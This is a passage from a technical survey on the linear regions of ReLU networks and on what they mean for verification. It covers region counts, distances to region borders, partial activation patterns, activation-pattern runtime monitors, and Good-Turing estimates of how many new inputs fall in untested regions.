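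Qi, Wei and colleagues looked more closely at that failure in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026). They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, and counted every region in the square containing the points. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
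| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The number of regions rose with the number of labels to memorize up to a point, then fell sharply. With 10,000 points, the network had only 41 regions and also failed to form a useful decision boundary, so the low count seems to result from failed training rather than an efficient solution to a hard task. The count also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the usual optimizer left 452 regions after 10,000 epochs, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962, only 16% fewer than at the start.

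None of these networks had close to its maximum number of regions, which is at least 34 million for a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. But the experiments all use small networks, and they count regions either in an input space with few dimensions or on a low-dimensional slice of a larger one.

### With many inputs, the number is enormous

Even a small image classifier has too many regions in its full input space for "surprisingly few" to apply. Suppose its first layer has 100 neurons, takes 784 pixels as input, and has weights in general position. Because there are fewer neurons than inputs, Zaslavsky's formula gives $2^{100}$ regions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Later layers can only divide these regions further.

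The theorem does not contradict this, because for $N \le d$ it allows all $2^N$ patterns in every unit of volume. Its limit is still too high to exclude anything when $N$ is somewhat larger than $d$. For 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, $N^d/d!$ is more than $10^{421}$, while 1,000 neurons have only $2^{1000}$ patterns, or about $10^{301}$. With $T = 1$, the formula falls below $2^N$ only once the network has about 2,400 neurons.

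Some of the $2^{100}$ regions lie wholly outside the permitted range of pixel values, and most of the others contain nothing that looks like a digit. MNIST has 70,000 images, so fewer than one region in $10^{25}$ can contain one. There are too many regions for a proof to check each one. For extending a test result, though, the number of regions matters less than the size of those that inputs fall into.

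### The distance to the nearest border

For an input $x$, the distance to the nearest border of its region is

$$\min_{\text{neurons}} \frac{|z(x) - t|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the size of the preactivation, and the denominator is how fast it can change per unit of distance. In the exclusive-or network at $(0.2, 0.2)$, the smaller preactivation is 0.4 and both gradients have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the radius is $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, the same distance as in the GeoCert example. Computing this radius for any ReLU network takes one run of the network, plus one gradient per neuron.

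Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a random network, the average distance from a random point to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, $N$. The total area of the borders per unit of volume is roughly proportional to $N$, so the points within $\varepsilon$ of a border fill a share of space roughly proportional to $\varepsilon N$. If $\varepsilon$ is a small enough multiple of $1/N$, most points are more than $\varepsilon$ from any border.

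The constant depends on how concentrated the biases are. In the MNIST experiments the biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which gives a peak density of about 400 and makes the guarantee 400 times weaker than it would be with a peak density of 1. The measured average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ across several networks and throughout training, with similar results for random inputs, training images and test images. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes the distance as bounded above and below by a constant over $N$, but Hanin and Rolnick prove only the lower bound, and the upper one comes from these measurements.

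For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the radius ranges from 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the 255 brightness steps is 0.0039. A ball of the larger radius around a digit image contains only images that differ from it by one step in at most three pixels, and a ball of the smaller radius contains no other image.

Verifiers often have to handle much larger changes, such as 2/255 in every pixel at once. With 784 pixels, such a change has a length of up to 0.22, which is at least 28 times the average distance to a border. Verifiers therefore need bounds and case splits even for images that look identical to a person.

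A region can extend much farther in other directions than it does toward its nearest border. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to any given border, so a random change typically has to be about 28 times as long as the shortest change that reaches that border, though it may cross a different border first. An adversary who can choose the direction needs only the shortest change.

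Individual distances can also be far from the average. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, they varied over many orders of magnitude, and training hardly changed their distribution. Hanin and Rolnick attribute the shortest distances to many small regions. A tester should therefore compute the radius for each input rather than rely on $1/N$.

### Where training puts the borders

Both 2019 papers found that the regions first grow and then shrink during training. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network first learns general patterns and later fits small regions to individual examples. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) trained networks on digit images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels and saw the same rise and fall in the distance to the region border. They also bounded the number of regions in a ball around each image by finding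 which neurons might switch between active and inactive within the ball. If none do, the whole ball lies in one region. The number of images with a ball of radius 0.4 inside one region almost always grew until training converged, although it sometimes dipped slightly just before.

Longer training adds another phase. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured the density of borders near a data point $x$, which they call local complexity. They choose a set of random perpendicular directions, take the points at a small distance $r$ from $x$ both ways along each, and run them through the network. In each layer they count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others. The count is approximate because the layers deform the neighbourhood, but the deformation was small for $r$ up to about 0.014 in the convolutional network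 they checked.

The density near the training data fell, rose, and then fell again as borders moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary. A network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, entered this last phase after about 10,000 training steps. The MNIST runs in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* lasted 20 epochs, or about 9,400 steps, so they may have ended too early to show it.

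At about the same time, the network began to withstand adversarial images, long after it had learned to classify ordinary ones. Humayun and colleagues regard this as a form of grokking, in which a network improves well after it fits its training data. They saw similar changes in convolutional networks on small colour photographs. The "always" in their title is too strong, since they also report that grokking does not happen with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

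Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give local complexity an exact definition. They add a little Gaussian noise to the biases of a trained network, and take the expected area of border per unit of volume in a vanishingly small ball around an input. Averaging over the data distribution gives the local complexity, which is approximately

$$\sum_{\text{neurons}} \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z(x)\|\,\rho(z(x))\big].$$

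The sum includes a neuron only at inputs where a chain of active neurons connects it to the output. The density $\rho$ is now a narrow bell curve around the neuron's trained threshold, so local complexity is high when many neurons are close to switching at typical inputs and have steep gradients there. Local complexity is the earlier crossing integral applied to one particular network instead of networks with random weights.

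Patel and Montúfar prove that a network has low local complexity if its layers map the data onto low-dimensional surfaces. They also link local complexity to robustness by proving that it limits the average size of the output's gradient over the data. In an MNIST experiment like Humayun's, both quantities dropped late in training as robustness rose. However, the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can magnify a change. If they can magnify it a lot, a network with few borders near its data can still have steep gradients, and the two quantities do not always move together. How training lowers local complexity is an open problem.

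If the borders gather between classes, fewer of them should lie between two inputs of the same class than between two inputs of different classes. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) makes this comparison by counting switches along segments between held-out data points. A formula accurately predicts the counts before training. How the counts change after training depends strongly on whether the two endpoints belong to the same class.

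The training objective also affects the number and size of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared ordinary classifiers with networks that learn without labels, for example by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. They counted regions in a plane through three MNIST images of different digits. The classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy. SimCLR, a method without labels, had 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy. Its regions had nearly three times the area on average, which makes them about 1.7 times as wide.

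Part of the difference could come from the lower accuracy, but a comparison at equal accuracy shows a difference in the same direction. SupCon, a method that uses labels, needed about 7,200 regions to reach 84%. All these accuracies are low for MNIST, so it is unclear whether the difference would persist in more accurate networks.

Developers can also influence the density of regions directly. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) adds a penalty early in training that keeps preactivations small, which moves borders toward the data and creates more regions there. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this improved accuracy early in training and left final accuracy about the same or slightly better. Someone who wants test results to cover more untested inputs would want fewer regions near the data, and it is encouraging that final accuracy seems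 to change little across quite different densities.

Small regions matter less if the maps of neighbouring regions are nearly equal. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found this in many regions of trained networks. An exact proof must still handle each map separately or bound the difference between them.

### Neighbours

Gaines and Bi give a short proof that a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average. They remove the border of one neuron in the last layer and assume that the remaining $R$ regions have $F \le dR$ faces between them. The other borders cut the removed border into $r$ pieces, which meet along $s$ edges. The removed border has one dimension fewer, so the same bound gives $s \le (d-1)r$.

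Putting the border back splits $r$ regions in two. It adds $r$ new faces and splits $s$ old ones, so there are now $R + r$ regions and $F + r + s$ faces, and

$$F + r + s \;\le\; dR + r + (d-1)r \;=\; d(R + r).$$

The rule therefore still holds after each added neuron. Every face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. This average is at most $2d$. In a plane the limit is 4, and the regions that Muthivhi and van Zyl measured had about 3.5 sides on average.

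Any region can also be reached from any other by crossing few boundaries. Gaines and Bi prove an upper limit on the number of crossings that depends on the network's width and depth but not on its number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 83,521. The estimated number of crossings between the two most distant regions was much lower, at 76 with four inputs and 71 with five, even though the networks with five inputs had eight times as many regions.

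Regions that contain data differ from the rest in how many neighbours they have. Gaines and Bi identified the regions containing 10,000 training points in each of three networks, for house prices, digits and small photographs. These regions tended to have more than $2d$ neighbours. For digits and photographs, they analysed only the last few layers, whose inputs are 5 or 10 numbers computed by earlier layers, so those regions divide the space of these numbers rather than the space of images.

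They don't establish the cause. Size may be part of it, since a large region is more likely to contain a data point and probably has more faces. If so, the average region is a poor guide to the regions that contain tested inputs, which would be larger than average but also have more borders across which the network's map can change.

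## 2019 to 2026: partial activation patterns that cover many regions

Regions around real images are usually too small to contain a second real image, so a proof about one region rarely applies to new inputs. A partial activation pattern covers more inputs by fixing the states of only the neurons that matter. It includes every input that puts those neurons in those states, whatever the states of the others. In a network with 100 neurons, a pattern that fixes ten can cover up to $2^{90}$ (about $10^{27}$) full patterns.

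*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example network. Its first two neurons have preactivations $x - y$ and $x + y$ and outputs $p$ and $q$. The next two have preactivations $0.5p - 0.2q$ and $-0.5p + 0.1q$ and outputs $r$ and $s$. The score for class 1 is $r - s$, and the score for class 2 is $s - r$.

The input $(1, -1)$ turns on the first and third neurons. Its region is the 90° wedge where $x > y$ and $x + y \le 0$. If we fix only the third neuron as on, $r$ is positive and $0.5p$ is greater than $0.2q$. That makes the fourth preactivation negative, so $s$ is 0 and the network predicts class 1. The second neuron can now be on or off, which widens the wedge to about 158°. The wider wedge contains two regions with different maps. The score for class 1 is $0.5x - 0.5y$ in one and $0.3x - 0.7y$ in the other.

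The network is no longer a single affine map on the set, so a single linear program cannot prove the property. The proof requires a verifier, which may have to split the free neurons into cases. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most versions of this checking problem are coNP-complete.

The set may also be non-convex. Gopinath and colleagues prove that it is convex if the pattern fixes every neuron that feeds into a neuron it fixes. Otherwise it is a union of convex pieces, which need not touch. Suppose a later neuron has the preactivation $b(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $b$ is the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. This neuron is off for $x \le \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $x \ge \tfrac{3}{2}$, and on in between. Tests at 0 and 2 would therefore prove nothing about 1, even for a convex property.

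### Learning patterns from data

Gopinath and colleagues find candidate patterns with a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether a certain neuron is on.

1. Run a data set through the network. For each input, record the neuron states in one layer and whether the output has the desired property.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the property from the states.
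3. Keep each path through the tree on which every input in the data has the property. The answers along the path form a partial pattern.
4. Starting with the patterns that match the most data, ask a verifier to prove that every matching input has the property.
5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, also fix the neurons in that layer whose state is the same for all matching data. If that fails too, fix the whole layer as it is for one input, and if even that fails, drop the pattern.

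In the small network, "first neuron on, second off" is a usable pattern for class 1. "Both on" is not, because $(1, 0)$ and $(4, 3)$ each turn on the first two neurons, but only $(1, 0)$ belongs to class 1.

They applied this to one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. One pattern in the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict", matched 109,417 inputs, or 28%. The verifier rejected this pattern at first, then took five minutes to prove a version that fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. By contrast, 3,600 convex patterns, each taking about a minute to prove, together covered only 5,532 of these inputs.

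A proved pattern can also shorten other proofs. One can prove that every input in some set gets the advice "clear of conflict" by showing that they all match the pattern, which involves only the layers up to the fifth. For one property, this took 7 minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

On MNIST, in a network with ten layers of ten neurons, a pattern that fixed all 100 neurons matched one training image. A pattern of six neurons in the seventh layer matched 5,145. The same list has a pattern for the digit zero that matches 19,962 images, but the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so not all of the counts can be right.

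Step 4 matters because a pattern can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates the method and also allows thresholds other than zero. In a convolutional network that classifies digits, one pattern for the digit two had no exceptions in the training data. On held-out images, it matched 18% of the twos, but 5% of the images it matched were either not twos or twos that the network misclassified. After 20 minutes, the verifier had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and run out of time on the other three.

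A rule for the digit five did better, matching 78% of held-out fives, and the proof took 15 seconds. But this rule sets limits on the ten numbers in the last layer, evidently one per digit, and requires the number for five to be high, which builds much of the conclusion into the rule. The proof also covers only a box around the training images that match the rule.

### Relaxing the pattern of one input

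Gopinath and colleagues' second method starts from the full pattern of a single input and frees whole layers, beginning with the last, for as long as the verifier can still prove the property. In the first layer where the proof fails, it tries freeing the neurons one by one. Earlier layers stay fixed, so the set is always convex. From $(1, -1)$ in the small network, the method ends with "first on, second off", the original 90° wedge. It cannot find the wider wedge, which requires freeing an earlier neuron while fixing a later one.

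The method also cannot relax the pattern if a decision boundary crosses the starting region, because then even the full pattern does not imply the property. It can only return the part of the region where the property holds. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora, 2020) avoids this problem by relaxing the pattern against a different statement that is certain to hold in the starting region.

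Take the network

$$f(x, y) = \max(0, x) - 0.1\max(0, y) - 1,$$

with $x$ at most 3 and $y$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the output must be positive. At $(1.4, -0.5)$ the output is 0.4, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The map there is $x - 1$, which is positive only for $x > 1$. The older method frees nothing and returns the rectangle with $x > 1$ and $y \le 0$, which has an area of 2.

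Dingliwal and colleagues choose a slack $\varepsilon$, here 0.2, which is half the starting output. They free neurons as long as the verifier can prove that the output stays above $x - 1 - \varepsilon$. The second neuron lowers the output by at most 0.1, so they can free it. They then add the condition $x - 1 \ge \varepsilon$, which makes the output positive. The resulting region contains every point with $x \ge 1.2$, whatever $y$ is, and has area 3.6. A larger $\varepsilon$ frees more neurons but makes the added condition stricter.

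They tested this on a network with 22 neurons that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. The training data, from a set of 768 records, produced 127 full patterns, and the older method could not begin relaxing 53 of them. Starting from one input per pattern, the new method covered more training inputs than the older one in 50 cases and the same number in 41. On MNIST they tried two starting images, and coverage rose from 343 training images to 397 for one of them. They measured coverage only on training data, so we can't infer from these results how many new inputs would match.

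### One pattern for a whole class

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a single activation pattern across all layers that most inputs of a class share. They run the training images of one digit through the network and count how often each neuron is on. The pattern fixes a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of the images, and as off if it is off for at least that share. All other neurons are free. Lowering $\delta$ fixes more neurons, so fewer images match the pattern.

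The experiments used MNIST networks from VNN-COMP with four or six layers of 256 neurons. The verifier Marabou checked whether the network classifies every input that matches the pattern for the digit one as a one, anywhere in the input space. With $\delta = 1$, the pattern matched 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of ones and eight images of other digits, and Marabou found counterexamples. With $\delta = 0.99$, it matched 959 of the ones, or 84%, and no other digits, and Marabou proved the property. With $\delta = 0.9$, it matched only 126 of the ones.

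The 84% is the best result for any digit. Geng and colleagues' counts at $\delta = 0.99$, added up over all ten digits, show that 78% of test images match the pattern of their own digit. They also proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits.

Balls around known images cover far less. The distance between two images here is the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two MNIST images of the same digit are always much more than 0.05 apart, which was the largest radius in VNN-COMP 2021, so balls of that size around the training images contain no test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found no test images within a radius of 0.2 either. A better verifier would not help much. For one image of the digit 1, the closest training image of a 1 was 0.53 away, but an image that the network misclassifies was only 0.2 away.

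A class pattern needs only one proof, not one per image, and a single run of the network then shows whether a new image matches. A proof about a ball covers every small change to the image, but a proof about a class pattern no longer applies if a small change moves the image out of the pattern.

Geng and colleagues combined the two for small colour photographs. They took seven photographs, each with known counterexamples in a ball of radius 0.012 around it, and sought a proof only for the inputs in the ball that match the class pattern. In a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, the proof succeeded for six of the seven with $\delta = 0.9$, and for three with a radius ten times as large. Each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

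### Freeing the neurons a proof does not need

A neuron can be in the same state for nearly all images of the digit 1 without having any role in the proof. Geng and colleagues (2024) therefore start with a proved class pattern and free its neurons one at a time, a procedure they call Coarsen. After each step they run the verifier again, and if the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes, they fix the neuron again. The table compares the patterns before and after Coarsen for an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons and a breast cancer classifier with 128.

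| Class | Neurons fixed before | Test inputs matched | Neurons fixed after | Test inputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 | 81.4% | 31 | 95.4% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 | 80.3% | 32 | 94.4% |

The reduced pattern for the digit one matches almost as many test images as the earlier pattern with $\delta = 1$, which the verifier had refuted. So choosing the neurons needed for the proof works much better than choosing neurons by frequency.

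There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The starting coverage for the digit one is 70% in this paper, compared with 84% in the 2022 work with the same $\delta$. The paper's appendix gives identical figures for several other digits, which looks like a copying error. Its definition of a valid pattern also allows proofs that hold only within a ball, and the coverage figures would mean much less if the digit proofs were restricted in this way.

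Coarsen calls the verifier once per fixed neuron, which took 751 calls for the digit zero. A faster version, StochCoarsen, frees random groups of neurons and needed 33 calls to find a pattern that matched 93.0% of the test images. A third method, OptAdvPrune, compares the class pattern with the patterns of adversarial images, keeps the neurons whose states differ, and calls the verifier only at the end.

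None of these methods can yet produce a proof for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, even though Geng and colleagues considered only the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. The estimated patterns rejected every adversarial image they tried, but this does not prove that the patterns would reject all such images. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) builds on these class patterns to extract logical rules, using a learned threshold for each neuron instead of whether it is on or off.

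A pattern can cover most test images of a class without covering most of the input space that belongs to the class. Geng and colleagues also plotted the irregularly shaped area where ACAS Xu advises a weak left turn in one kind of encounter. Balls around three reference points covered 4% of this area. A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26% of it, and 32% after coarsening.

### Monitors that look for new patterns

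Activation patterns can also be useful without a proof. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a monitor that checks whether an input resembles the training data. For each class, it stores the patterns that correctly classified training images produce in a layer near the output. When the network is in use, the monitor compares each input's pattern with those stored for the predicted class, and warns if it differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons.

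They tested it on MNIST and on German traffic signs, where they monitored only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, and only for the stop sign class.

| Data | Differences allowed | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.1% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
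| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.2% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.5% |

When the monitor allows no differences, about nine in ten warnings are false alarms. If it allows more differences, each warning is more reliable, but it misses more errors. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The strictest monitor caught about 69% of these errors, and the most lenient caught about 16%.

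False alarms were also a problem in a laboratory test with a vehicle on a race track. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, explains that the training data were only a finite sample of normal conditions, and small changes in the light were enough to produce new patterns. Cheng computed which neurons could switch under a small change to each training image and left those neurons free in the stored pattern. This reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, and the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

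*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a similar monitor that checks only the neurons that are always on or always off for a class, and warns when too many of them deviate.

### Gaps in the data

All these methods derive their patterns from data, so gaps in the data carry over to the patterns. If the training set has no sevens with a crossbar, the pattern for seven may exclude them. This is a serious problem for patterns without a proof. Gopinath and colleagues used 497 images to mine rules that predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classifies correctly. Two rules that were always right on the training images were right for only 67% and 36% of the held-out images they matched. When a monitor raises no alarm, that doesn't prove the classification is correct either, since a wrongly classified image can produce a familiar pattern.

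A proof partly answers the objection, because it covers every input that matches the pattern, including inputs unlike anything in the data. A gap in the data therefore cannot make the proved statement false, though the crossed sevens would have no guarantee. The answer is weaker for *Prophecy*, where the proof holds only in a box whose limits come from the training images.

The proof's usefulness still depends on the data, because the 98.8% coverage is an estimate from test images and could be much lower for digits from another country or scanner. The proof also establishes only what the network answers, not what the image shows. In the 2022 MNIST counts, 24 test images match the pattern of a digit other than their label. If that pattern has a proof, the network's answer is certain to differ from the label. Geng and colleagues point out that some of these images look ambiguous to people too.

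When a class pattern has a proof, gaps in the data mainly reduce its coverage. An operator can measure coverage because checking whether an input matches the pattern takes one run of the network. The operator can then count the inputs in actual use that have no guarantee and send them to a person or a backup system.

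## 2021 to 2026: how often two inputs share a region

An operator can measure the coverage of full activation patterns in the same way, by checking how often a new input lands in a region that already contains a tested one. This frequency is the share of new inputs that the network computes exactly as it computed a tested input, and the total number of regions does not determine it. A network could have $10^{30}$ regions and still send 99% of its real inputs to fifty of them. Fifty linear programs would then determine whether a property holds for nearly every input the network receives in use. Another network could have far fewer regions but spread its inputs so thinly that no two share one.

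### One image per region

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, examined trained classifiers for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran each data set through a network, recorded the activation pattern of every image, and counted the distinct patterns. If $n$ images fall into $m$ regions, the redundancy ratio is

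$$\frac{n - m}{n}.$$

The ratio is 0 when every image has a region to itself and close to 1 when many images share a few regions. Five images in three regions give a ratio of 0.4. The paper also describes the ratio as the proportion of images that share a pattern with others, which is not quite right because that proportion can be up to twice the ratio. For example, two images in one region give a ratio of 0.5, but both share a pattern, so the proportion is 1.

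The ratio was almost zero for all nine convolutional networks tested, most of them residual networks, and for fully connected networks of ordinary width. Almost every region that held any training image held exactly one. This is why the title compares the networks to hash encoders, functions that give each item its own short code.

Very narrow networks can have a much higher ratio. On MNIST, the ratio for networks with a single hidden layer was near 1 at the smallest widths and fell to almost 0 as the width increased toward 100. The smallest network had three neurons, which allow at most eight patterns for 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, networks with five layers of ten neurons had a ratio of only about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images, and the ratio was again close to 0 in wider networks.

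A rough calculation shows why width matters. Suppose that two random digits put any given neuron in different states with probability 0.2, independently of the other neurons. The probability that they agree on every neuron is $0.8^3$, or about one half, with three neurons, but $0.8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, with 100. Ten thousand images form about 50 million pairs, so with 100 neurons the expected number of pairs that share a region is about 0.01. Real neurons are not independent, and two similar digits agree more often than two random ones, but the chance of sharing a region still shrinks quickly as neurons are added.

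The images seem to be separated even before training. An untrained network on MNIST also had a ratio of almost 0, because random weights already cut the space finely enough. More training data lowered the ratio further, even when the test set stayed the same size. Collecting more data to improve a network may therefore also make it rarer for two inputs to share a region.

He and colleagues also looked at the layers separately, in networks with five layers of 40 neurons. The first layer's pattern alone distinguished almost all the CIFAR-10 images. In later layers, taken individually, more images shared a pattern. This fits the results on partial patterns, where fixing neurons in a late layer and leaving the earlier ones free covered many more inputs.

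Random inputs gave the opposite result. When He and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin and ran them through networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones much as they were. That may be part of the explanation, but the two kinds of input also differ in scale, although He and colleagues consider them comparable because the pixels run from 0 to 1. In 784 dimensions, nearly every point in such a ball has a length close to 1, while a typical digit image has a length of about 9. The random points are therefore much closer together than the digits, which by itself makes them more likely to share a region. Whatever the cause, a count made on random inputs can be a very poor estimate for real ones.

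### Occupancy and saturation

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (October 2026) uses occupancy, which is the number of regions that hold data divided by the number of data points. Occupancy equals 1 minus the redundancy ratio. A singleton region is a region that holds exactly one data point.

The study reduced each MNIST image to between 2 and 20 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. It then trained networks with three equal-sized layers on these numbers and computed the occupancy for the 10,000 test images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

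| Neurons per layer | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.049 | 0.195 | 0.518 | 0.743 | 0.783 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.452 | 0.874 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.317 | 0.826 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Occupancy near 1 is called saturation, and it means that almost no images share a region. Networks with 50 neurons per layer saturate with only five input dimensions, and a full MNIST image has 784. With seven neurons per layer, occupancy stays near 0.1 for any number of input dimensions.

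The networks with low occupancy classified digits poorly. Test accuracy was below 50% with two inputs. A network with three layers of three neurons put the 10,000 images into about 40 regions but classified only about 60% of them correctly. The study used only fully connected networks and left convolutional and residual ones to future work, noting that nearly every data point has its own region in those networks, as He and colleagues had found.

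A network can also put most inputs in regions of their own when the data is tabular, though tabular data has fewer inputs than images. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) trained networks with four layers of 40 neurons on several data sets in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. On a task with one input, 1,600 training points fell into 64 regions. On credit records with 35 features, about 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, an occupancy of 0.94 regions per record.

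### The chance that the next input is new

Occupancy describes the inputs already collected, whereas a tester wants the probability that the next one falls in a region without a test. A formula from wartime codebreaking estimates it. Operators of the German navy's Enigma machine picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to be one already used, according to McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method with Turing's permission and explained it in terms of animals. If a random sample of $N$ animals includes $n_1$ species that occur exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

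$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

The chance that the next input falls in an untested region is about the number of regions that contain exactly one tested input, divided by the number of inputs tested. The same formula estimates the chance that the next animal sampled belongs to a new species, with inputs as the animals and regions as the species.

To see why, we can add the next input to the $N$ tests and shuffle all $N + 1$. The last input in the shuffled order is in a new region exactly when no other input shares its region. Every input is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is in a new region equals the expected share of inputs that are alone in their regions. The share among the first $N$ is almost the same, and McAllester and Schapire prove that the average error is at most $1/N$. The argument holds for any number of regions of any size.

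Suppose a tester runs 10,000 inputs and finds 9,700 of them alone in their regions, while the other 300 form 150 pairs. Then about $9{,}700/10{,}000 = 97\%$ of new inputs will fall outside every tested region. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of this estimate is at most $0.6179/N$ for $N$ tests. With 10,000 tests, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points.

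Good also gives a formula for the species already seen. The probability that the next animal belongs to any of the species that occur exactly $r$ times in the sample is about $(r+1)\,n_{r+1}/N$, where $n_{r+1}$ is the number of species that occur $r + 1$ times. In the example, the 9,700 singleton regions together receive only about $2 \times 150/10{,}000 = 3\%$ of new inputs. Even if the tester solved a linear program successfully in each of the 9,850 occupied regions, the guarantees would cover only about 3% of future inputs.

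Doubling the number of tests from 10,000 to 20,000 would lower the share of new inputs that fall in untested regions only from 97% to about 94%. The first 10,000 tests reached regions that contain 3% of new inputs, and the next 10,000 would mostly reach other regions of about the same size.

The study from October 2026 reports the share of held-out points that are alone in their regions, which is the same number that Good's formula gives, though the study does not mention the formula. The table shows this share for two of the study's data sets, one of artificial points in a plane that belong to seven classes and one of breast cancer samples with 30 measurements each.

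| Data | Three layers of | Regions | Held-out points | Points alone in their region | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 5 neurons | 59 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 97.9% |
| Points in a plane | 25 neurons | 607 | 2,000 | 13.3% | 99.5% |
| Breast cancer | 5 neurons | 21 | 114 | 8.1% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 25 neurons | 103 | 114 | 84.0% | 97.2% |

The two breast cancer networks are almost equally accurate, but a new sample has about an 8% chance of landing in an untested region in the narrow network, compared with about 84% in the wide one. With only 114 points, these estimates can easily be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to close the gap. On a task this easy, the narrow network is the better choice for someone who wants test results to carry over to new samples. There is no sign that image networks can gain the same advantage with so little effect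 on accuracy.

For the MNIST networks, the study's tables list only the occupancy, but this is enough to calculate a lower limit on the share of points that are alone in their region. Every other occupied region holds at least two points, so if the occupancy is $\rho$, at least a share $2\rho - 1$ of the points are alone. For three layers of 25 neurons and ten inputs, this is $2 \times 0.954 - 1$, or about 91%. For the credit records it is about 88%, but those are training records and the share may differ for new ones, so held-out inputs are safer for this calculation.

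The estimate can also give good news, and then a tester will want a guarantee as well as a typical error. McAllester and Schapire prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true chance of an untested region is at most

$$\frac{n_1}{N} + (2\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.09. If only 1% of the tests were alone in their regions, the tester could claim that at most about 10% of new inputs will fall in untested regions.

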